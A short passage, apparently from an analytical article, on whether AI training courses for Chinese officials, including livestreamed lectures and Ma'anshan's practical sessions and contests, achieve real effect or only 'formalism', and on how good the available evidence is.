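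The Party calls work that looks diligent but achieves little "formalism". Training that organisers measure by attendance can be criticised as formalism, especially when officials can leave a livestream running while they do something else. Sun Liping's complaint about merely putting lectures online also applies. Short courses have a similar problem. *干部培训参考* (2022), a journal of the academy that trains China's education officials, published an article by Wang Chenglong on the "dilemma" of giving them a lasting effect.

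Even a shallow lecture may be worthwhile if it leads officials to try a tool they would otherwise have ignored. Practical sessions and contests like Ma'anshan's also require officials to do more than attend. The 300 suggestions from its officials suggest that some of them were thinking about how to use AI, although the number of suggestions, like the number of viewers, may be poor evidence of what officials learned. The mine and the camera system are better evidence because they exist outside the classroom, but the newspaper does not say whether they work well or resulted from the training.
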